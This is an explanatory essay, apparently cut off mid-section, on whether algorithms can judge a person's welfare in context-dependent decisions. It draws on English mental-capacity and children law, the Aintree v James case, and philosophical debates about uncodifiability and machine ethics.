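# Whether algorithms can judge human welfare and interests in context-dependent decisions

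## What does it take to judge a person's welfare in a particular case?

A person's welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well the person's life goes for them. A person's interests are the things that make their life go better or worse, whether or not the person currently wants them. Officials and professionals often judge other people's welfare, as when a family court decides where a child will live, a doctor decides whether to operate on an unconscious patient, or a social worker decides whether an old man can safely stay in his flat. Hospitals and public bodies now use or are considering software for parts of this work, and lawyers, doctors, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of it software can do.

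In a context-dependent decision, a person's welfare is hard to judge because the same fact can count differently, or not at all, depending on the other facts of the case. A house move might get one child out of a bad school but cut another off from the grandmother who is bringing her up. Judging whether a move is good for a child therefore requires knowing that child's circumstances.

### Three accounts of welfare

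Philosophers have three main accounts of what welfare consists in, and each one would have a decision-maker look for different evidence.

According to hedonism, only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. On the simplest version, the best option for someone is the one that gives them the most pleasure minus suffering over the rest of their life. A decision-maker would need to know how each option will feel, how intensely and for how long. If the person cannot speak, the evidence has to come from their face, pulse and behaviour. A standard worry is that the theory makes the person too passive. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives the example of a government that puts a happiness drug into the water supply. Everyone would feel better, but most people doubt that this alone would make their lives go well.

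Desire theories identify welfare with getting what one wants, so the relevant evidence is what the person wants and how strongly. One can often just ask, but Tasioulas points out that wants can rest on prejudice or false information, and that people in oppressive circumstances may adapt their wants to what little they can get. Many defenders of the theory reply that only informed desires count, the ones a person would have if he knew the relevant facts. That answers part of the objection, but the decision-maker now has to estimate what someone would want in circumstances that have never existed.

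On the third account, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Tasioulas names achievement, understanding, friendship and play. A decision-maker who accepts such a list must find out which of these goods a person's life contains, which it could still contain, and how much each matters in that life. The list provides no common scale for comparing friendship with achievement, and Tasioulas thinks that often none exists. He argues that teaching may suit a person better than surgery even if there is no single best profession for that person, only a limited range of choices that are no worse than one another. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.

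The three accounts agree in a great many cases. All three count pain as bad for a person, because it feels bad, people want to avoid it, and it interferes with nearly everything on any list of what is good for people. Judges and doctors can therefore usually work without choosing among the accounts, and English law has never required them to choose. The accounts disagree when, for example, a patient suffers badly and still wants to go on living, or seems content in a condition he once dreaded.

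### Best interests and substituted judgement

In medical ethics, a surrogate is someone who decides for a patient left unable to do so by illness or injury. Surrogates can follow two standards. In a substituted judgement, the surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. In a best-interests judgement, the surrogate asks what would be best for the patient, all things considered. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) presents best interests as the standard for patients whose preferences nobody knows.

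Substituted judgement and best interests can support different decisions, because people who are able to choose often choose against their own interests. A man might have left hospital too early to attend his daughter's wedding, or given up something he needed for his brother's sake. A faithful substituted judgement would reproduce both choices. Substituted judgement also differs from the desire theory of welfare, though they are easily confused. What someone would have chosen is evidence of what he wanted, but people want things for others as well as for themselves. It is also hard to know what someone would have chosen, and close relatives often guess wrong.

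In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone who decides for an adult without capacity (the legal term for the ability to make the decision in question) to act in that person's best interests. The Act's official explanatory notes describe this as an objective test, not a substituted judgement (deciding as the person would have decided). The practice is more mixed. The Law Commission, whose 1995 report Parliament largely followed, wanted the test to have a strong element of substituted judgement, including any altruism the person would have shown. The Act accordingly tells decision-makers to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, though these do not settle the decision.

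### The case of David James

The first case under the Act to reach the UK Supreme Court shows how the ingredients combine. It concerned David James, a professional musician of about 68 who had worked in music for more than fifty years. Lady Hale gave the judgment in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), and the other four judges agreed.

Mr James went into hospital in May 2012 with a minor problem left over from earlier cancer surgery. He caught an infection there, his lungs and kidneys began to fail, and doctors put him on a ventilator in the critical care unit. Over the following months he had a stroke, recurring infections that led to multiple organ failure, and a cardiac arrest that required six minutes of resuscitation. From July his doctors believed he could no longer make decisions about his treatment. He still recognised his wife and kissed her when she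 leaned in. He turned the pages of a newspaper, smiling, though the doctor watching could not tell whether he was reading it.

In September the hospital trust asked the Court of Protection, which handles such cases, to declare that withholding three treatments would be in his best interests if his condition worsened and he needed them. The treatments were powerful drugs to raise dangerously low blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which can break ribs. The clinical team agreed unanimously that withholding them would be in his best interests, but his family disagreed. They said that he had pulled through every infection so far, that he enjoyed their visits, and that he had been determined to beat cancer and would feel the same way now.

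Mr Justice Peter Jackson heard the case on 5 and 6 December and refused the declarations. He thought the arguments for withholding treatment undervalued the non-medical side of Mr James's life, above all a family life "of the closest and most meaningful kind". He thought further CPR was unlikely to be in Mr James's interests, but would not rule it out in advance while the condition was still fluctuating. Mr James then got much worse, and by 18 December he was comatose or nearly so. Efforts to support his breathing and blood pressure that day clearly distressed him. Three days later the Court of Appeal granted the declaration. Mr James died on 31 December after another cardiac arrest.

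The Supreme Court still gave his widow permission to appeal, because the issues were important and the two lower courts had approached his best interests so differently. It held that the trial judge had been right about the law and was entitled to reach the result he did, and that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result for the wrong reasons. Both results could stand, though they concerned the same man and the same three treatments, because the facts had changed in the two weeks between them.

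### The work inside the decision

By the time of the trial, the two sides agreed on a good deal. Their lawyers even drew up a joint list of the considerations for and against treatment. The right-hand column below shows what kind of claim each one is.

| Consideration | Side | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Life itself has value, and treatment may lengthen his | For | A value and a prediction |
| He has a measurable quality of life, gains pleasure from it, and has improved at times as well as deteriorated | For | Fact |
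| He would probably want treatment until it became hopeless | For | A reading of his own values |
| His family strongly believes that it is not yet hopeless | For | A fact about the family, and evidence about him |
| It would not be right for him to die amid bitterness and grievance | For | A value and a prediction |
| He has severe physical and neurological damage and is very unlikely to regain independence; each setback leaves him worse placed | Against | Fact and prediction |
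| The treatment may not work | Against | Prediction |
| The treatment would be extremely hard to endure | Against | A prediction of his experience |
| A prolonged, excruciating and undignified death is not in his interests | Against | A value and a prediction |

The sorting is rough, and some rows could fit in another category, but it shows that much of the work is prediction, which statistical software does best. The list also mixes all three accounts of welfare without comment, since it includes his pleasure, his wants, and the value of life and dignity as such.

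The checklist in section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also mixes fact-finding, prediction and interpretation. Some steps require the decision-maker to establish facts, such as who cares for the person and what he once put in writing. The decision-maker must also predict whether and when the person will regain capacity, in case the decision can wait until then. Other steps require interpreting the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced him.

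Even someone with access to a person's records can easily misjudge that person's values. The independent specialist in the James case, Dr Danbury, at first advised that even the current treatment was inappropriate, because Mr James would never again function as a musician. He had assumed that the most prominent fact of Mr James's biography was what made his life worth living. He later withdrew the point, but the judge gave his second assessment no additional weight.

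Section 4 also requires decision-makers to encourage the person to take part as far as is practicable, and to take account of the views of carers and others interested in his welfare. Talking to them produces information, but the explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give a further reason for involving the person himself, which is that lacking capacity is no ground for excluding him from the process. Nobody may base the decision merely on age or appearance, or on a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. The notes give the example of assuming that a physically disabled person will have a poor quality of life and so should not receive treatment.

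### What the checklist leaves undecided

The decision-maker must then weigh the factors, but the statute does not set out how, and Parliament left "best interests" undefined. The explanatory notes describe the listed factors as non-exhaustive and add that none has more weight or priority than another. This is better read as meaning that the weights are not fixed in advance than that every factor counts equally in every case. According to the same notes, a carefully considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight, and the Supreme Court approved the great weight that the trial judge gave to Mr James's family life. The courts do start from a strong presumption in favour of staying alive, but other considerations can defeat it.

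The judges also had to interpret the words of the code of practice under the Act, which allows withholding life-sustaining treatment that is futile or overly burdensome, or where there is no prospect of recovery. They all accepted this guidance but read it differently. Peter Jackson, the trial judge, considered a treatment futile if it did not work or brought the patient no benefit, and took recovery to mean returning to a quality of life that Mr James would think worthwhile. Sir Alan Ward in the Court of Appeal considered treatment futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least relieving the underlying illness, and took recovery to mean enough health to avert death. The same medical evidence leads to opposite answers under these two readings. Lady Hale agreed with Peter Jackson, reasoning that a patient with an incurable illness may have a life very well worth living.

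The judges also disagreed about whose point of view matters. Lady Justice Arden thought that a court in doubt about a patient's wishes should assume he would act as a reasonable person would, and she thought a reasonable person would refuse these treatments. Lady Hale rejected this, writing that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". She added that his wishes need not prevail, any more than a fully capable patient's must, and that they may have changed under the strain of the illness. The Act also sets no rule for how far past wishes should give way to present ones.

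She described good practice rather than giving a formula. "The most that can be said", in her view, was that decision-makers should look at the patient's welfare in the widest sense, social and psychological as well as medical. They should consider what the treatment involves, its chances of success and its likely outcome, try to put themselves in the patient's place, and consult the people around him. This remains the approach to best interests. In June 2026 the Supreme Court changed the law on a related issue, replacing a fixed test for when care arrangements amount to a deprivation of liberty with a broader assessment of all the circumstances (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment*, 2026). The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) confirms that the duty to act in a person's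 best interests is unchanged.

### The welfare of children

English law has a second checklist, for courts deciding about a child's upbringing. Under the *Children Act 1989* the child's welfare is the court's paramount consideration. In contested cases the court must have regard to seven matters, including the child's wishes and feelings (in the light of age and understanding), the child's needs, the likely effect of any change, any harm the child has suffered or is at risk of suffering, and how capable the parents are of meeting the child's needs. Like the adult list, this one gives its items no weights. The biggest difference is that the adult list includes the person's beliefs and values, and the children's list has no equivalent. A small child has no history of settled beliefs and values to consult, so the court relies more on prediction and on other people's ideas of a good childhood.

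Unlike the adult checklist, the Children Act also contains a general statement of what is good for people. Since 2014, courts in certain disputes have had to presume that each parent's involvement will further the child's welfare, unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption does not cover a parent whose involvement in any form would put the child at risk of harm. Even with these exceptions, critics said it encouraged courts to put contact with both parents ahead of the individual child's welfare. In October 2025, the Ministry of Justice announced in *Family Justice* (2025), a written statement to the UK Parliament, that the government would repeal the presumption when parliamentary time allowed. A review had found that unsupervised, face-to-face contact was the most likely outcome of applications, even in cases with allegations or findings of domestic abuse. The ministry added that the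 presumption was a contributing factor but not the main one.

If the presumption of parental involvement were repealed, courts would start from a neutral position, according to the New Law Journal's *Bill to repeal presumption of parental involvement* (2026). The bill had its third reading in the House of Commons on 13 October 2026 and still has to pass the Lords. The Transparency Project's *Repeal of the presumption of parental involvement* (2026), by volunteers who follow the family courts, predicts no dramatic change in decisions, partly because courts already cite the presumption less often than they used to.

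### Three kinds of software

Three main kinds of software can be used in decisions like these. They differ in where their content comes from and which part of the judgement they could take over.

The oldest approach uses hand-written rules. People who know the field write down conditions and consequences, and a program applies them. For example, a claimant qualifies if her savings are below a certain sum and she pays rent. A hospital could put much of section 4 into such a program, which might keep a case open until the doctor has recorded whom she consulted and whether the patient may regain capacity. Anyone can read the rules and work out what the program will do, but it can respond only to circumstances that the people who wrote the rules foresaw.

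A risk score is a number, estimated from past records, for how likely an outcome is in a given case. To build one, a developer picks an outcome that the records show, such as death within thirty days, and collects past cases in which the result is known. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best separate the cases that ended in that outcome from those that did not. One common form is

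p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where the x's are recorded features of the case (age, blood pressure, earlier admissions), the b's are the fitted weights, and p is the estimated probability. In the James case a score of this kind could have estimated the chance that CPR would restart his heart. It could not have compared that chance with broken ribs or another month of visits from his wife. For that, someone would have to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity to stand in for the thing one cares about, and treat its prediction as the decision. Tasioulas criticises Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein for a step of this sort. In their work on inconsistent human judgement, he argues, they treat bail essentially as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and so push aside the gravity of the charge and what detention would do to the accused's dependants.

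A preference predictor uses the same statistical technique to estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Ahmad describes designs that would draw on health records, earlier treatment decisions, clinical notes, data from wearable devices and recorded conversations. As of his 2025 paper, no hospital had put a preference predictor into clinical practice. Such a tool would address the part of the checklist that concerns wishes and values, and it would be a form of substituted judgement. Under English law, its output could at most be one input to the best-interests decision.

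Language models, such as those behind chat assistants, answer in ordinary language. Developers first train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then to give answers that people rate as good. No one has to decide beforehand which features of a case the system will take in. A user could type out the whole story of Mr James, including the newspaper, and receive several pages that list the considerations, weigh them and reach a conclusion. Of the three kinds, only this one produces output that has the form of a complete welfare judgement. Finding out whether the conclusion depends on the facts about the man or mainly resembles the way judges write requires separate testing.

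### Four questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about whether software can judge a person's welfare are often asking different questions. Someone who says that a machine cannot judge what is good for a patient may mean that it will get the answer wrong, that no one could write the program, that only a being with a conscience can judge at all, or that a hospital should not let it try.

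A system's verdict can be right only if a right verdict exists. Lady Hale cites with approval an earlier ruling that there can logically be only one best option for a patient. Later in the same judgment, she says she would probably have declared against CPR on the evidence Peter Jackson had, but she declines to call his refusal to do so wrong. She held that appeal courts should be very slow to call a judge wrong in cases this sensitive. The two positions are compatible, since there may be one best answer that no court can identify with confidence. Tasioulas would go further and expect several answers to be equally eligible in some cases. Either way, anyone who tests software by its agreement with one judge will count as errors some verdicts that an appeal court would have let stand. A verdict can still be plainly mistaken, as in Lady Hale's example of giving a patient food he dislikes when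 equally nutritious food is available.

A separate question is whether judgements of welfare can be codified, meaning stated as a finite set of rules that can be applied without further judgement. Judges have long doubted this, one of them citing the "infinite variety of the human condition". If they are right, hand-written rules cannot cover every case. That would not directly show whether systems that learn from examples can succeed, because people also reach good verdicts without being able to state the rules behind them. Even a complete set of rules could produce bad verdicts, because the rules themselves may be bad.

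Judging a person's welfare may also require a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be held answerable for what it does. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 assumes a human decision-maker. Where life is at stake, that person must not be "motivated by a desire to bring about his death", and anyone other than a court complies with the section only if he reasonably believes that the decision is in the person's best interests. These are conditions on motive and belief, and a program that has neither could not satisfy them. But the Act was written for people, so it is poor evidence about what a correct verdict requires. A system with no motives could conceivably make recommendations that a careful judge would endorse every time.

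Even if such a system existed, it might not be legitimate to let it decide. Tasioulas compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. For a diagnosis, he suggests, accuracy may be all that matters, and the patient can be largely indifferent to whether a doctor or a machine made it. But something would be lost if a robot judge passed sentence, even if it were less biased than a human, because citizens owe each other a kind of reciprocity that a machine can't take part in, and because nobody could hold it to account as they can a judge. Decisions about welfare don't fit neatly into either category. Estimating the chance that CPR would restart David James's heart is close to a diagnosis. Whether his remaining life was worth the suffering that treatment would cause is a different kind of question, and his wife and children were able to dispute it before a judge who owed them reasons.

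## Can such judgements be written down as rules?

English judges have declined to supply a formula for weighing the facts about a person's welfare, and some philosophers think nobody could supply one. These philosophers argue that no finite set of rules, applied mechanically, gives the right verdict in every case, a view known as the uncodifiability thesis.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the thesis for morality as a whole. Welfare is a narrower subject, since a doctor asking what is best for one patient does not have to share out a scarce drug or punish anybody. It might follow rules even if morality does not, but that depends largely on what welfare is. If hedonism is true, a single rule covers every case: maximise pleasure minus suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), however, separates standards, which explain why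 an act is right, from guides, which people can use to decide. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but an investor can't pick shares with it. The hedonist's rule likewise can't guide a decision until someone can measure what each option will feel like. Anyone who accepts several goods with no common scale can't give even a one-line standard.

### McDowell on kindness

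McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, uses kindness as an example. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts because it does. McDowell finds it implausible that any reasonably adult outlook could be reduced to general principles from which she could deduce what to do, given the facts of the case. Even if she wrote herself a very subtle code, he argues, she would sooner or later meet a case where following it to the letter seemed wrong to her, and this could happen without any change in her views.

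In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. McDowell describes the friend as both in trouble and open to being comforted. A rule to comfort friends in trouble omits the second condition, and it takes some acquaintance with the friend to tell whether she meets it. Another friend in the same trouble might prefer an evening alone. Sparing people's feelings is not always right either, because sometimes the fact that matters is that someone else has a right. McDowell denies that anyone can rank such concerns in advance for every predicament life may bring, so a kind person cannot look up which fact matters most.

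McDowell also denies that good judgement always consists in adding up the considerations on each side. On his view, when a brave person sees that she must stay at her post, the danger gives her no reason to leave, rather than a reason outweighed by her reasons for staying. He calls this silencing, and it would be hard to represent in any method that gives every consideration a score.

McDowell appeals to what happens when people try to write codes, but he spends more effort attacking the assumption that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state. He uses an example of Wittgenstein's, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 without trouble, but after 1,000 writes 1,004 and 1,008 and thinks he is going on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted both the teacher's rule and his own. So even in arithmetic, a formula does not guarantee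 that people will apply it alike. People apply it alike because they share a sense of what is similar to what. McDowell infers that a judgement can be rational with no formula behind it. This removes one argument for codifiability, but it does not prove that codes must fail, since arithmetic, as he agrees, does have formulas.

### Ross and Dancy on how reasons behave

In 1930, W. D. Ross kept general principles but did not expect them to settle cases. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, lists Ross's six kinds of duty: those arising from one's own past acts (keeping promises, repairing wrongs), those arising from what others have done, and duties of justice, beneficence (doing good), self-improvement and non-maleficence (not doing harm). Each gives a pro tanto reason, which counts for or against an act but can be outweighed.

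Suppose a woman promised her father that he would never go into a care home, but he now falls most nights and has twice left the gas on. His safety may outweigh her promise. On Ross's account the promise still has force, which would explain why she owes him an apology and frequent visits. Duties like these are easy to write down, but Ross has no rule for how much each one weighs in a given case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes him as a generalist (a believer in principles) about single duties and a particularist (an opponent of principles) about what one should do overall. Henry Richardson, a later philosopher, complained that weighing duties by intuition is arbitrary.

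Jonathan Dancy doubts even the single principles. According to his doctrine of holism, a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another and make no difference in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of illegality, which is often a reason not to do something but can be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that interferes in private life. In a welfare case, a care home might consider putting a photograph of a confused woman's late husband beside her bed. The fact that it shows her husband is a reason to put it there if the marriage was happy, a reason to leave it in a drawer if he beat her, and no reason either way if she no longer knows who he is.

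A good reply from a follower of Ross is that comfort always counts in favour and distress always counts against, and that the reminder was only a sign of one or the other. This reply is stronger for welfare than for morality in general, because it is hard to think of a case in which a person's pain, taken by itself, is good for her. Holism is compatible with a few reasons that never vary. But hospital records contain diagnoses, ages and marriages, from which someone has to infer comfort and distress, and such facts can count in favour in one case and against in another.

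Holism on its own is no obstacle to writing rules. The simple risk-score formula gives each recorded feature one weight, so that the feature always pushes the estimate the same way. A designer who wants the photograph to count both ways can add a term for the combination. Let x₁ be 1 if the photograph reminds the woman of her husband and 0 if not, let x₂ be 1 if he was violent and 0 if not, and score the photograph as

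2x₁ − 5x₁x₂

The score is 2 if the photograph reminds her of a peaceful marriage, −3 if it reminds her of a violent one, and 0 if it reminds her of nobody. But there might be a great many such terms. Twenty yes-or-no features make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 possible cases. Nobody can carefully choose a weight for each of those by hand, and if Dancy is right, a feature's effect in familiar cases doesn't guarantee its effect in a new one.

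### Adding detail to principles

Medical ethicists have tried to make principles easier to apply to cases by making them more detailed. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook dominates the field, use four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. In early editions they balanced these against one another. Later they adopted specification, a method Richardson had named and defined. This means adding clauses to a general norm about what is to be done, when, how, by whom or to whom, so that anything that satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one.

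For instance, "respect autonomy" becomes a duty to follow advance directives, the instructions about future treatment that patients gave while competent, once they no longer are. Specification can also remove conflicts. If a patient refuses a treatment that would help him, autonomy conflicts with beneficence. One might then restrict the duty to respect autonomy to competent refusals, and the duty of beneficence to benefits that are large and certain. Richardson expects that once the norms are specific enough for the context, it will be sufficiently obvious what to do.

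The advance-directive rule shows how exceptions can multiply. A man might write that he wants no antibiotics if he ever has dementia, and later have both dementia and pneumonia, yet spend his days cheerfully watching the birds. One could add an exception for contented patients, and then an exception to that for patients whose contentment comes from sedatives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the frequency of exceptions, and of exceptions to exceptions, is the main motive for giving up on principles altogether.

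Furlan argues that such judgements cannot be written down as rules, but some of his objections are much stronger than others. The weakest is that the possible combinations of facts are potentially infinite, so no finite principle could account for them all. A finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "add 2" does. Infinite variety would prevent the judgements from being written as rules only if the facts also lacked any pattern that a finite rule could follow, and whether they do is the question in dispute.

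He also objects that a complete specification would resemble the American tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages. He predicts that every clash between rules would require another rule, until each situation had its own. This is a serious objection to a code for human use, since nurses can't consult 70,000 pages at a bedside. But a computer can search them in moments, so someone who favours software might treat the code's length as a reason to automate it.

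Furlan also objects that when autonomy and beneficence conflict, an ethicist who adds clauses must first decide which principle should give way, and how far. That decision requires the ranking that specification was meant to make unnecessary. Automation would not solve this problem, because a program can apply the clause about contented patients only after someone has decided that contentment should override a written refusal.

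### From uncodifiability to the limits of machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use uncodifiability against machines. Their subject is autonomous weapons, but their first argument does not depend on that. (Their second, that machines cannot act for the right reasons, concerns moral agency.) In steps, the first argument is this:

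1. Human moral judgement is not codifiable: no list of rules captures it.
2. Moral judgement therefore takes some further ability. This might be the ability to adjust principles and verdicts about cases until they cohere, to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, to exercise moral imagination, or to have moral experiences with a particular felt character.
3. Robots cannot, even in principle, have any of these abilities.
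4. So robots cannot, even in principle, replicate human moral judgement.
5. It is therefore morally problematic to deploy them with that aim.

Applied to a hospital, the argument would lead to the conclusion that no program should judge a patient's welfare in place of a person.

Even people who are not particularists can accept the opening premise that moral judgement cannot be codified. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that nobody could frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. But this premise implies only that a machine limited to applying written rules will fall short. To extend the conclusion to every machine, Purves and colleagues also need the claim that robots must lack all the other abilities, which does not follow from anything about rules. Whether a machine could have moral experiences is a question about consciousness, but its ability to pick out the facts that matter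 in a patient's case is at least partly a matter of performance, which people can test.

### Three claims about rules

"Uncodifiable" can mean several things, and only some of them would trouble a developer.

The claim that such judgements cannot be written down as rules might mean that no function links descriptions to verdicts, where a function is anything that assigns one verdict to each full description of a case. Hardly anyone goes this far, because most philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If two patients were exactly alike in their bodies, histories, relationships and wishes, the same treatment would be best for both. Supervenience guarantees that a function exists, even if the only way to write it out is an endless table with one case on each line. If several options are equally good, as Tasioulas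 thinks they sometimes are, the verdict for that case is that any of them will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that such a table would not amount to moral principles, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

Particularists more often deny that any finite rule could state the function. In Richard Holton's version, each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains all of them.

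A further claim is that no learner can acquire the function, in the sense of getting new cases right after seeing a limited number of old ones. The argument about robots needs something like this claim for machines, but McDowell rejects it outright for human beings. He is struck that a pupil who has been shown what to do in a few instances, with some explanation of why, can go on to new ones without further advice. He thinks such teaching sharpens the pupil's sense of which situations are alike, and he finds this easier to believe than that the pupil somehow divines a universal formula from a handful of examples.

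### Learning without a formula

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue instead that because people can learn to make such judgements, the connection between descriptions of acts and verdicts on them must be codifiable. New information can reverse a verdict more than once. We judge it wrong to have broken a promise, then right when we hear that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we hear that many more people died as a result. Yet people learn from finitely many cases to make such judgements about new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible unless the descriptions had some pattern that people could pick up. The pattern may be as hard to state as whatever unites all games, but without one, nothing would distinguish the acts that people call right from those they call wrong.

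Furlan replies that there is a pattern but it can't be codified. He compares moral judgement with judgement of art. A critic can point to harmony or proportion to explain why a painting is good, yet no step-by-step procedure produces good paintings. His second comparison, with crows, is weaker. He says that someone who has seen a thousand black crows has found a pattern, though the next crow may be white. But that pattern can be written down as "most crows are black". A competent judge of welfare also does more than follow a trend, because she can recognise exceptions.

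This quarrel matters less to someone building software than it appears to, because both sides agree that people learn from a finite number of cases, and neither can produce the finished rule. Machine learning was invented for such situations. A developer who can't say, in terms of pixels, what distinguishes a cat from a fox can collect thousands of labelled photographs and have a model's numbers adjusted automatically until its outputs fit the labels, without anyone stating a rule for cats. If judging welfare is similar, the failure of hand-written rules is no evidence that a trained model would fail.

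A particularist could object that a trained model is itself a rule, since it is a finite list of numbers and some arithmetic that a computer applies mechanically. That is true, so defenders of the thesis have to specify what they mean. They might mean that no finite mechanism could reach the right verdicts. This would exclude trained models, but nothing in McDowell's discussion supports so strong a claim, and it would also exclude people unless people are more than finite mechanisms. Or they might mean that nobody can state, in words, rules that another person could apply without judgement. This claim is much more plausible, and a trained model is not a counterexample to it.

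McDowell gives a better reason for caution about machines. His pupil succeeds "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life". Any finite set of examples is consistent with endlessly many ways of going on, and the pupil finds the usual one because she and her teacher are amused, hurt and outraged by much the same things. A program has no such background, except whatever it can pick up from what people have written and said. It might agree with its teachers on every ordinary case and then diverge, like a pupil who seems to have learned to add 2 but writes 1,004 after 1,000. Tests on ordinary cases would not reveal the difference, so anyone checking whether a system has learned to judge welfare has to test it on strange ones.

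Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, follow Wittgenstein in holding that whether a person is following a rule depends on a community that can correct them. They open with a story about the playwright Jean Kerr, who, before a dinner party, told her three young sons to keep out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and keep their bicycles off the front steps. She didn't think to forbid eating the daisies on the dining table, and they ate them. Any parent could have told the boys that they had missed the point, but Seo and Thorson warn that there may be no such agreed community for ethical rules. The judges in the James case read the word "futile" in incompatible ways, so a developer using their decisions as training examples would have had to choose whose reading to teach.

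### A program that learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built health care programs that combine Ross's duties with machine learning. Hooker and Kim work through one of their cases in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. A system reminds a patient to take a medicine at the time his doctor prescribed. Taking it then would make him a little more comfortable, but he doesn't want it. The system must decide whether to notify the person overseeing his care.

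The method gives each option a score for how far it satisfies or violates three duties. Hooker and Kim use these scores:

| Option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Neither option causes harm. Notifying secures the small benefit but overrides the patient's choice, and not notifying does the reverse. The Andersons took the correct answer, not to notify, from the work of the biomedical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The Andersons scored other variations in the same way and used inductive logic programming to search for a general rule that yields the approved answer in all the cases. The rule it found is that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and there is either some violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

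In the medicine case, the loss of comfort is not severe and nobody suffers harm, so the rule does not justify interfering. If missing the dose were dangerous, the result would depend on whether the refusal was fully autonomous. If it was, the rule would not justify a challenge, however great the danger.

The result counts against the idea that learning from cases can never produce a readable rule. But the program's only input about the man who doesn't want his tablet was a set of scores, (0, 1, −2). Someone had already decided which duties were relevant, how much the comfort mattered and how badly a notification would infringe his autonomy. If he refuses because the tablets make him sick, or because he has mistaken the evening for the morning, the scores ought to change, but the program cannot change them because they are its input. McDowell could fairly reply that whoever chose the duties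 and scores made the judgements that he thinks cannot be codified.

Hooker and Kim object that the method rests on human intuition. The Andersons acknowledge this but argue that thinking long and deeply about ethics produces expertise. Hooker and Kim answer that irrelevant features of a situation sway people's moral intuitions, and that ethicists do no better than others. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. As they acknowledge, the review they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their beliefs and does not test their intuitions. Their objection about disagreement is stronger. The Andersons would not let a machine choose where ethicists disagree, but not choosing is also a choice, because a reminder system that makes no decision notifies no one.

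Hooker and Kim also object to adding up scores. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison, and that each of 10,000 shareholders would gain one point of benefit. To forbid this, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people stand to profit. This is a good objection to any program that totals its scores, but the rule about challenging patients uses thresholds instead. Hooker and Kim accept that the scoring works in the medicine case, where the patient is the only beneficiary.

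Some writers would replace intuition with tests of consistency. Under one such test, I may act on my reasons only if I can rationally believe that I could still do so if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. A shoplifter who steals a watch because nobody is guarding it fails, since the shop would lock up its watches if everyone in his position stole one. Such a test can rule out bad reasons without relying on intuitions about cases, but it does not measure how much good a tablet does a patient. It is hard to see how one could check a system's judgement of that except against people's considered verdicts, starting with the patient's if he can give one.

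### The halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) directs his argument at systems that learn their moral principles from data. If the argument succeeds, it defeats the reply that a trained model needs no stated rule. He relies on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a program will stop or run for ever. If a program H could do this for any program and any input, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text, and then does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

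Passamonti describes a moral decision as a computation that checks whether an act has some moral property, such as being permissible, and is consistent with the agent's earlier commitments. He imagines a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After the drone locks on to an airbase, civilians gather beside the base. The drone must reconsider, and if the computation never ends, the strike goes ahead by default. By Turing's theorem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can guarantee beforehand that the drone will reach a new decision. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in the time available, so he concludes that the drone is not a moral agent.

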